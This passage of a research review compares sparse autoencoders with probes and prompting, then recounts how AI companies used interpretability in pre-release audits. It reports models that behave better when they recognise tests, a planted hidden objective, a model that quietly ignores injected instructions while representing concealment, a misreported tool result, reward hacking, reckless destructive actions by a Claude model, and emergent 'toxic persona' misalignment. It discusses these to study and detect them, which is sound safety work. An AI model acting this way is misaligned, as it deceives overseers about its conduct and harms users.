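These two studies used open models with at most 9 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers ran a similar comparison on an earlier version of GPT-4o, a commercial model, and got a better result for autoencoders. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained an autoencoder with about half a million latents on 136 billion tokens of general text and then 7.7 billion tokens of chats. They tested it on detecting harassment, violence, the model's own factual errors, and the sentiment of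 film reviews. They compared four methods:

- **Ordinary probe:** a linear probe on the activations at the last token.
- **Autoencoder probe:** a linear probe on about 1,000 latents, using each one's highest activation in the text.
- **Prompted probe:** the researchers add a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text, then apply a linear probe to the last token.
- **Direct question:** they ask GPT-4o the same question and compare how strongly it favours "Yes" and "No", with no training examples.

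The autoencoder probe generally beat the ordinary one, but the prompted probe needed fewer examples than either. With plenty of examples, the prompted and autoencoder probes were about equally good, and combining them added little. On sentiment, however, the autoencoder probe did worse than the others when examples were scarce. The researchers thought this was because it used the highest activation across the text, when the last token already held most of the relevant information.

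For harassment and violence, they also trained probes on English text alone and tested them on other languages, then ran a similar test between single messages and conversations. In two of these four cases, the autoencoder probe generalised worse than the ordinary one at the same level of performance on familiar data. The prompted probe did at least as well as the ordinary one in all four.

Tillman and Mossing recommend autoencoder probes when a company can train the autoencoder in advance but can't run extra computation on every text. The probes are useful in that case, because a prompted probe has to run the model again over the text. But some of their advantage over the ordinary probe may have come from using more tokens. The autoencoder probe used the whole text, while the ordinary probe used only the last token, and the comparison did not include the attention-based baseline that had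 halved the autoencoders' win rate in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. Tillman and Mossing also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat all their methods at detecting restricted content.

### How much labelled data the baselines need

A linear probe needs labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder trains without any. This could matter for rare behaviour, such as a model deliberately deceiving its users, for which a company might have only a few confirmed cases.

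*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested probes trained on one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), rather than an equally small number, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Having a language model write one extra example for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Probes on larger models also tended to need fewer positive examples, so the data problem may ease as models grow. However, spam is an easy concept, and new kinds of deception could be much harder to detect.

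Autoencoders can be trained without labels, but they lose much of this advantage when used as detectors, because the probes in all these studies used labels to choose the latents. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes training autoencoders only on safe text and treating unusual activations as suspicious. This method doesn't need harmful examples, but it still requires a collection of text known to be safe.

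Marks argues for a different use, where people can name an unwanted concept but have no data that isolates it. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. They removed this dependence by switching off the latents that looked gender-related, without using any examples labelled for gender. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task less impressive, but says few other methods could work on harder versions of it. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, because the effort spent on interpretability could go into creating the missing data.

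### Steering a model's output

Latents can be used to steer a model as well as to detect concepts. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, turning up one latent made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such steering works reliably, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from existing descriptions of latents in Google's autoencoders.

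For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ordinary requests. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{request} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well if the steered model mentions the concept constantly but doesn't follow the request. The table gives averages over both models, with AUC for detection and the 0-to-2 score for steering.

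| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows show that much of the detection gap came from poor descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, its AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoder often had a suitable latent with a different description. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Linear probes were also excellent at detection and poor at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well isn't necessarily good for steering.

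The average steering score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while the autoencoders scored about 0.16 to 0.17 on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but prompting depends on how well a model follows instructions, so it is a stronger alternative to autoencoders on a commercial model than on a small one.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebutted *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents in the 9-billion-parameter model to topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

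This is good evidence that the earlier test underrated some latents, but the two results are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues started from a fixed list of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a well-matched latent. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags than with the old descriptions, so the tags were probably easier. The method also needs labelled data, which removes one of the main reasons to prefer an autoencoder. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than in products.

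### Autoencoders trained on random weights

A latent that fails at a practical task can still seem meaningful, and automated interpretability scores have been a major reason to think latents are meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested those scores by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing.

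A language model described each latent from texts that activated it. It then received new texts with certain tokens marked and predicted whether the latent activated on those tokens. In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

One likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most sentences. Suppose that the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where z is a list of mostly zeros showing which words or other features are present, and the columns of D are their directions. A random weight matrix W turns this into

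$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The random layer changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can still find a latent for the word "bank" in the layer's output, and a language model can easily describe that latent. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that a random MLP could preserve this structure or even make it sparser.

The result undermines a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, but it doesn't show that latents from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while latents in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The result also doesn't refute the evidence from steering experiments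 on Claude 3 Sonnet, where changing a latent changed the output in a way that matched its description.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each latent's decoder direction started out random and had to stay close to its starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, the partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones:

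| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, the directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so training could turn them by up to 37 degrees. That is a fairly loose limit, and these autoencoders were far from purely random. Their scores are better evidence that the usual measures are insensitive than that trained latents are arbitrary.

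### Finding concepts nobody asked for

In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the successes and failures. They argue that sparse autoencoders may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Researchers can only train a linear probe for a property they have already thought of. An autoencoder gives them thousands of candidate properties, and they can look through those that differ between two sets of texts.

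While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues found that one of the autoencoder latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They realised that only the harmless set contained questions, and they fixed this and other differences between the sets before training any of the final probes. The autoencoder therefore helped improve the data for the baseline that later outperformed it.

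Simpler methods can also be used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that appeared to distinguish human from AI-written text but mostly responded to punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts in their dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. The autoencoder still had a practical advantage because its latents already had descriptions, and it can separate several causes that a single probe would mix together.

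The argument that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery is plausible, and most of the negative results do not refute it. A latent that suggests a hypothesis can be useful even if it is a poor detector, because researchers can check the hypothesis with other methods. But few studies have measured whether autoencoders lead people to more correct discoveries than simpler searches do, and the punctuation example suggests that any advantage may shrink once someone looks for a good alternative.

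### Whether smaller tests would have shown the problems

Some of these weaknesses were visible by 2023, when Bricken and colleagues found that latents from a one-layer model with shuffled weights could get a higher median automated score than those from the real model. Heap and colleagues say this check separated the two models well, but that description fits its human ratings better than its automated median. In their own experiments, the gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones, so a test on a small model could also have made the scores look more trustworthy than they were.

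Linear probes also outperformed sparse autoencoders in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations whose true features are known. For the 4,096 most common features, the probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder, a Matryoshka design that also used BatchTopK.

Korznikov and colleagues ran another artificial test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four modern designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so an artificial test can also make a method look better than it is if it leaves out a detail such as unequal frequencies. Conjecture's successful test in 2022 had only twice as many features as dimensions, while this one had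 32 times as many.

Other weaknesses could appear only in more capable models. A one-layer model can't follow instructions, so prompting would not have been a serious alternative, and such a model has no useful representation of harmful intent to detect. But testing for these weaknesses did not require a production model. Google DeepMind had trained autoencoders on models with up to 7 billion parameters by April 2024, a month before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. That paper included a small comparison of steering methods, on cases where latents already worked. *EIS XIII*, a commentary on the paper, argued that its examples did not yet show autoencoders to be competitive on practical debugging tasks.

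Earlier tests would probably have saved only some of the rework. The 113-dataset study found little sign that a year of new methods had made latents better for probing, so some of the effort spent on reducing reconstruction error might have gone elsewhere. But anyone training millions of latents would still have needed ways to deal with dead latents and to split the autoencoder across chips. An early failure would also have been hard to interpret. Even in 2025, with several negative results available, Smith and colleagues found it "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

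## How AI companies have used these methods on models they release

While researchers were comparing SAEs with simpler methods on open models, Anthropic began using SAEs to check its own models before release. It has documented this mainly in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described related work in research papers.

### A practice audit with a planted objective

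In March 2025, Anthropic practised such a check on a model built for the purpose. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Sam Marks and colleagues taught a language model which behaviours reward models (automated graders that guide training) wrongly score highly, then trained it to show those behaviours. Four teams looked for this hidden objective without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it. Between them, they used SAEs, prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and failed to find the objective.

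The exercise is weak evidence that SAEs in particular are useful, because the successful teams also had the training data, which could have revealed the objective without an SAE. A cleaner test would have given some teams the data and the model's internals but no SAE. The exercise is better evidence that an auditor with inside access can find things that an outsider would miss.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

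About six months later, Anthropic reported in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that it had used an SAE in an audit of the model's internals before release. As far as Anthropic knew, this was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals.

The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through fine-tuning. The SAE had at least a million latents, judging by their numbering. In a technique called model diffing, the team ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same texts, then ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.

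Some of the texts came from tests that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to delete incriminating files. Among the latents that rose most on these texts, several responded to fake, fictional or machine-generated content, and one responded to writing about AI safety. On one set of tests, the team measured the latents only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the rise there.

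Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it did. Anthropic calls recognising a test "evaluation awareness". A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is.

To measure the effect, the team steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE latents, and the other four were contrastive vectors. Each contrastive vector was the difference between the model's activations on two opposed prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario.

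| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic temptations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the synthetic temptations, steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model. The effect was small, though, since "a few per cent" on the sabotage test means one or a few of 50 responses. The team tuned the steering strength by hand and acknowledged that some directions might mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour.

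The evidence from unsteered behaviour was weaker. In 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, four of the latents distinguished misaligned responses from aligned ones only slightly better than chance, even among responses that did not mention a test. These latents explain little of the variation in the model's behaviour.

Anthropic also used a method that needs no access to activations, called logit diff amplification. It exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

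$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

If the new model scores a token at 2 and the old one scores it at 1, setting α to 1 gives an amplified score of 3. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about testing more frequent, and they often appeared earlier in the response. This supported the SAE result using a different method.

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some, but not all, of Claude Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour. Even under the steering that made it behave worst, the model was no more misaligned than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The audit therefore supported releasing the model, as behavioural tests already had, and Anthropic does not report that the audit changed its decision.

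### A change in training for Claude Opus 4.5

The audit affected how Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. The model's *System Card* (November 2025) explains that the company removed parts of its training that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness. In particular, it stopped training on scenarios like those it used to test for misaligned actions.

This is the clearest reported case of these methods contributing to a decision. The SAE contributed only partly, because Sonnet 4.5 had openly mentioned being tested and a company could have acted on that alone. The internal analysis added evidence that the model's recognition of being tested was growing during training and influenced its actions.

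The change worked only partly. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 and found that it mentioned being tested in 12.7% of responses without extended reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But the rate rose as training continued, and the final model's rate was similar to Sonnet 4.5's. Steering against evaluation awareness had a weaker effect than before, though Anthropic had changed the directions and some of the tests. In one set of tests, steering with random latents also increased misaligned behaviour somewhat, so part of the effect there probably came from the disturbance itself.

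Anthropic also used an SAE with about 3 million latents to investigate single conversations with Opus 4.5. In one test, a search tool returned invented news that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. An early snapshot of the model ignored the news and gave the user a cheerful account of progress in interpretability. Latents for prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model) were active on the false results. As the model answered, latents for ignoring such attacks and for "holding back one's true thoughts" were active.

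Training against prompt injection had probably taught the model to ignore suspicious text without mentioning it. When Anthropic monitored the same latents on a random sample of training transcripts, it found more cases, including one in which the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. The company was concerned that the model represented this as concealment and called for further work on the training. It did not report changing the training as a result.

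A latent for fraud and deception was harder to interpret. It was often active when a user asked Opus 4.5 to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. The model may have represented the role as deceptive, or it may have been checking whether the role was deceptive, and the latent's activity isn't enough to tell which.

### Attribution graphs for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic appears to have first used attribution graphs in a release assessment in February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three interpretability methods that the company used as practical tools: SAEs, attribution graphs and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a copy of the language model fine-tuned to take an activation as input and describe it in ordinary language.

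One attribution graph helped explain a false statement by Opus 4.6. A tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem, but the model reported that it had returned 491, the correct answer. The team had suspected a deliberate lie because of latents related to deception. The graph showed two competing routes to the answer, one from the tool's result and a stronger one from the model's own calculation while it read the question. The model had apparently substituted its own answer without planning to deceive.

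The other evidence complicated that account. After the model had written 491, latents for deception became active, and the activation oracle described the response as deceptive. Anthropic concluded that the model recognised the discrepancy only afterwards. The methods complemented each other here, because the deception latents alone would have suggested a worse explanation for how the answer arose.

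Another graph concerned a geometry problem whose answer was 24 but which the training data mistakenly labelled 48. During training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24, wrote 48, and wrote that it could not stop doing so. The graph traced the output to a latent for saying "48" that was already active while the model processed the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the faulty answer.

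Activation oracles also helped investigate why early versions of the model answered some English messages in other languages. One message described someone whose mother was asleep in the next room while they drank vodka at night, and the model replied in Russian. The oracle's description mentioned Russian at the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka, and an SAE latent for Russia became active at the same word. In all five transcripts the team examined, the oracle's descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it.

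Anthropic also monitored a fraction of the model's training transcripts for active latents linked to deception, distress and evaluation awareness, then had Claude filter the flagged cases. Evaluation awareness latents were active for a genuine reason in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts, and they helped identify a few types of training task that seemed to make the model suspicious.

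None of the misbehaviour that Anthropic found in Opus 4.6, by any method, was serious enough to affect its release assessment. The team used the graphs and oracles to explain behaviours it had already noticed, and used SAE monitoring to help select transcripts for further study.

### Later Claude models in 2026

Anthropic published the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* in April 2026, alongside its next major advance in capability. According to unofficial notes on the card, the company continued to use SAEs. *Section 4b* reports that an automated process again monitored training transcripts for latents related to deception, distress and reward hacking (satisfying a task's scoring rule without doing the task properly). *White-Box Interpretability* lists latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass", and describes how Anthropic used gradients to estimate which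 ones mattered to the output.

Anthropic also used interpretability in deciding whether its staff could use the model in tools that act on a computer. *Section 4a* describes a new 24-hour testing period required before such use, in which researchers from the interpretability, alignment and security teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later. The notes do not say how much SAEs contributed compared with the other checks.

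In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely seemed to distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Evaluation awareness had therefore persisted well after the first attempt to reduce it.

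### OpenAI and emergent misalignment

Since its GPT-4 paper, OpenAI's best-documented use of SAEs on a commercial model has been in a research study rather than a release assessment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., June 2025) examined why narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice on a single subject. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

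The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer and used model diffing to search for the cause:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misbehaviour.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most.
3. They added each latent's direction to the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour, and subtracted promising ones from the misaligned models to see whether the misbehaviour stopped.
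4. They read texts that strongly activated the ten latents with the largest effects.

The strongest latent responded to speech by morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to represent such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then have made these representations more active, because they help the model predict bad advice, and the model would have taken on the characters' other behaviour as well.

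In the team's main comparison, the rise in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, though the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning. It could equally be a false alarm, since they did not show that the models trained on 5% bad data misbehaved anywhere. A company would need to choose an alarm threshold for ordinary training runs, most of which change a model far more than this brief fine-tuning did.

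The search was also easier than a real audit. The team already knew what the misbehaviour was, could detect it automatically, and had prompts that produced it. When they discarded those prompts and used only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. An auditor working that way would have had to recognise that these latents mattered without a known misbehaviour to test them against.

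The researchers wrote that they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions. They did not measure this, but it fits the argument that SAEs are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for detecting known concepts. They also found that they could remedy the problem without an SAE by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred correct examples.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has reported using simpler methods on its commercial model, Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) examines probes that read Gemini's activations to detect misuse, and reports that the findings informed the probes Google deployed in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

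This filter runs on real use, unlike Anthropic's checks before release. Probes that worked on short inputs did badly on long ones, a problem that small tests can miss. This could happen if, for example, a probe gave each harmful token a score of 1 and every other token 0, then averaged the scores over the text. Fifty harmful tokens in a message of 100 tokens would give 0.5, but the same 50 in a document of 50,000 would give 0.001. Kramár and colleagues designed new types of probe to handle long inputs.

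Several of the researchers, including Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, had previously worked on SAEs. Google DeepMind's choice of probes for Gemini is consistent with its 2025 result on detecting harmful requests, but the company has not published a direct comparison of probes and SAEs on Gemini.

### The lag from demonstration to release assessment

The second lag is the time between the first result on a production model and the first reported use in a release assessment. For SAEs, it ended when Anthropic published the Sonnet 4.5 system card. Fortune (2025) reported on 6 October that Anthropic had published the card the previous week, so the date falls between 29 September and 5 October.

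| Method | First production-model result | First reported use in a release assessment | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Claude 3 Sonnet, 21 May 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 496–502 days |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 27 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 311–338 days |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 27 March 2025 | None in the cards for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | No end date |

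For SAEs, this second step took more than twice as long as the first, from the one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, which took 230 days. Together, the two steps took almost exactly two years.

Attribution graphs and transcoders need separate rows because Anthropic kept the graphs but changed what it built them from. It used cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but on Opus 4.6 it used "weakly causal crosscoders", a version of the multi-layer crosscoders it had studied earlier. In the terms used for rework, Anthropic replaced the transcoder.

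If a method counts as routine from its second use, SAEs became routine by 24 November 2025 with Opus 4.5, at most 552 days after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. By spring 2026, monitoring training transcripts with SAE latents looked like an established practice at Anthropic. It is harder to say whether attribution graphs were routine, because Anthropic applied them to selected transcripts rather than throughout training.

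These lags also depend on when Anthropic had a model to release and what it chose to publish. The practice audit of March 2025 came roughly ten months after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, so Anthropic was trying SAEs for auditing well before the first system card that reports their use. At OpenAI, about a year passed between the GPT-4 paper and the study of emergent misalignment. That study was not a release assessment, so OpenAI's second lag has no reported end.

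### Methods that joined or replaced SAEs

To suppress evaluation awareness, Anthropic gradually replaced SAE latents with simpler contrastive vectors. It used ten latents and four contrastive vectors for Sonnet 4.5, both kinds again for Opus 4.5, and only contrastive vectors for Opus 4.6. SAEs remained in use for model diffing and for monitoring training, where researchers need to examine many possible concepts at once.

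Contrastive vectors and linear probes also started on small models. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with a contrastive vector, the difference between its activations on two prompts. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, on image classifiers that were small by later standards. Both methods need far less rework than an SAE when the model grows, because they consist of one direction, or a few, instead of millions of latents that developers have to train and keep active.

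Activation oracles went from publication to use on a released model much faster. Anthropic built on a paper that Karvonen and colleagues had posted in December 2025, between 32 and 89 days before the Opus 4.6 card. That paper worked mainly with open models that had billions of parameters, so the method started below the frontier but above toy scale. The original oracles answered researchers' questions, but Anthropic had its oracles for Opus 4.6 write free-form descriptions of 256 tokens instead.

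An oracle's descriptions are easy to read but hard to check. In one example, the oracle received the activation at the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a line from the rhyme that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its description mentioned a rabbit as the likely answer, matching the earlier finding. It also included a guess that the text came from an informal web page written between 2015 and 2020. The description doesn't show which parts come from the activation and which are made up.

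Anthropic used oracles to measure unspoken evaluation awareness, which SAEs had only suggested. It took 50 random tokens from each response in a blackmail test and counted the response as aware if the oracle's description of any of them mentioned a test. Steering almost eliminated the model's spoken remarks about testing, but the oracle still found high rates of unspoken awareness. False alarms are likely because one description out of 50 is enough to count a response as aware. If each description had an independent 2% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, 64% of responses would count as aware even if none were. The fall in the rate after steering is therefore more informative than the rate itself.

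### What outsiders can check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that built the models. They choose which investigations to publish, and a successful explanation makes a better example than a graph nobody could interpret. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs succeeded on one prompt in four for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Opus 4.6 examples don't show whether the success rate is higher in release assessments, because the team picked the transcripts.

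A lack of published results from a company is also hard to interpret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may use SAEs internally without reporting it, and Anthropic may have dropped analyses that found nothing.

Long reports do not necessarily solve this. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong. But when Anthropic introduced its activation oracles for Opus 4.6, it left explaining how it had trained them to a later publication. Readers of the Sonnet 4.5 card can see the texts that activate a few selected latents, but can't run the SAE on their own texts.

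Apollo Research, an external organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided its results would provide little evidence about alignment, and it gave no formal assessment. Evidence from inside the model would be most valuable in such a case, and most of it came from Anthropic.

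Researchers outside the companies can test whether a finding extends to open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn applied SAE-based model diffing to four open models that fine-tuning had made misaligned. The latents that became more active were again related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

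This is good evidence that OpenAI's explanation applies beyond GPT-4o and beyond one company's SAE. Vetter and colleagues replicated only the general result, because they could not examine GPT-4o's activations. Anthropic's findings about particular Claude models are harder to replicate this way, because evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 depended on how Anthropic had trained it.

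## What the lags imply for planning interpretability research

Sparse autoencoders went from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet in 230 days, and Anthropic reported using them in a release assessment about 500 days later. The short first lag seems to favour research on small models, but the heavy rework seems to favour skipping them. The longer lag before use in a release assessment suggests starting years before anyone needs the tool.

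### What a short lag measures

Finding out whether SAEs were useful on production models took much longer than 230 days. Nanda, Engels and colleagues, whose team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, had hoped for a way to make any activation interpretable. Looking back in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they think the first six months after the one-layer paper, which is most of the 230 days, taught them little about whether that was possible. Researchers showed that "nothing broke" at frontier scale and lowered the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be.

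The team learned more from objective tests that stand in for the real goal, which it calls proxy tasks. One of these compared probes for harmful requests. Small-model work on SAEs therefore quickly proved valuable as a test of feasibility, but the short lag is poor evidence that it quickly produced a useful tool.

### Going straight to large models

Much of the rework dealt with problems that were mild or absent in small models, such as dead latents. Nanda and colleagues are wary of toy models and GPT-2 small because a researcher can easily spend months on quirks that don't generalise. They still see room for such projects but want a stronger case for each one.

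A newer method appears to have skipped the toy-model stage. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The paper's main measurements come from three commercial Claude models, though the team may have tried smaller models first without reporting it. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026, before it published the paper on 7 May.

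Rework alone is a weak argument for skipping small models, because small runs are much cheaper. Suppose a team has to try 20 designs, and a run costs $1,000 on a small model and $100,000 on a large one. Trying them all on the large model costs $2 million. Trying them on the small model and then running the best one on the large model costs $120,000. Even if so much changes at scale that the team needs six large runs, the total is $620,000.

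The histories favour starting with an intermediate-sized model over the smallest or largest. In January 2024, Anthropic observed that the field had explained parts of InceptionV1, a sophisticated image model, but had had little success explaining the MLP layers of much simpler, though real, networks. Anthropic later did most of its transcoder redesign on an 18-layer model, which was big enough to have features spread over many layers and small enough for repeated experiments.

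### A planning sum

Whether a method will be ready in time depends on four quantities:

$$\text{slack} = \text{time until needed} - (\text{porting} + \text{rework} + \text{validation})$$

Porting means getting the existing method to run on the large model, and validation means showing that its results are reliable enough to inform a decision. Negative slack means the tool arrives late.

Publication dates don't separate porting from rework, so the 230 days for SAEs cover both. The next 500 days or so are a rough proxy for validation time. They include time when Anthropic had other priorities, and they end at the first reported use, which doesn't prove the method was dependable. Attribution graphs took about 600 days in total, compared with about 730 for SAEs.

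One candidate for the time until needed is the wait for the next major model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June, or roughly one every 70 days.

| Time until needed | Porting and rework only (230 days) | With validation (730 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 days (one release interval) | 160 days late | 660 days late |
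| 1 year | 135 days early | 365 days late |
| 3 years | 865 days early | 365 days early |

At this pace, about three major models would appear during the short lag and ten during the long one. A method first shown on a small model on 1 January 2027 would be applied to a production model that August and used in a release assessment at the end of 2028.

Validation is the largest part of the lag. Halving it would save 250 days, while halving porting and rework together would save 115. But when a tool will be needed matters more than either saving, because estimates of that date differ by years. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic said it was plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. For a tool to be ready by the end of March 2027, its first small-model result would have had to appear by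 March 2025 with the long lag, or by August 2026 with the short one. If the tool isn't needed for five years, either lag leaves plenty of time.

The longer lag supports starting early, but how early depends on when the tool will be needed, which can't be inferred from the histories of SAEs and transcoders.

### What set the lags

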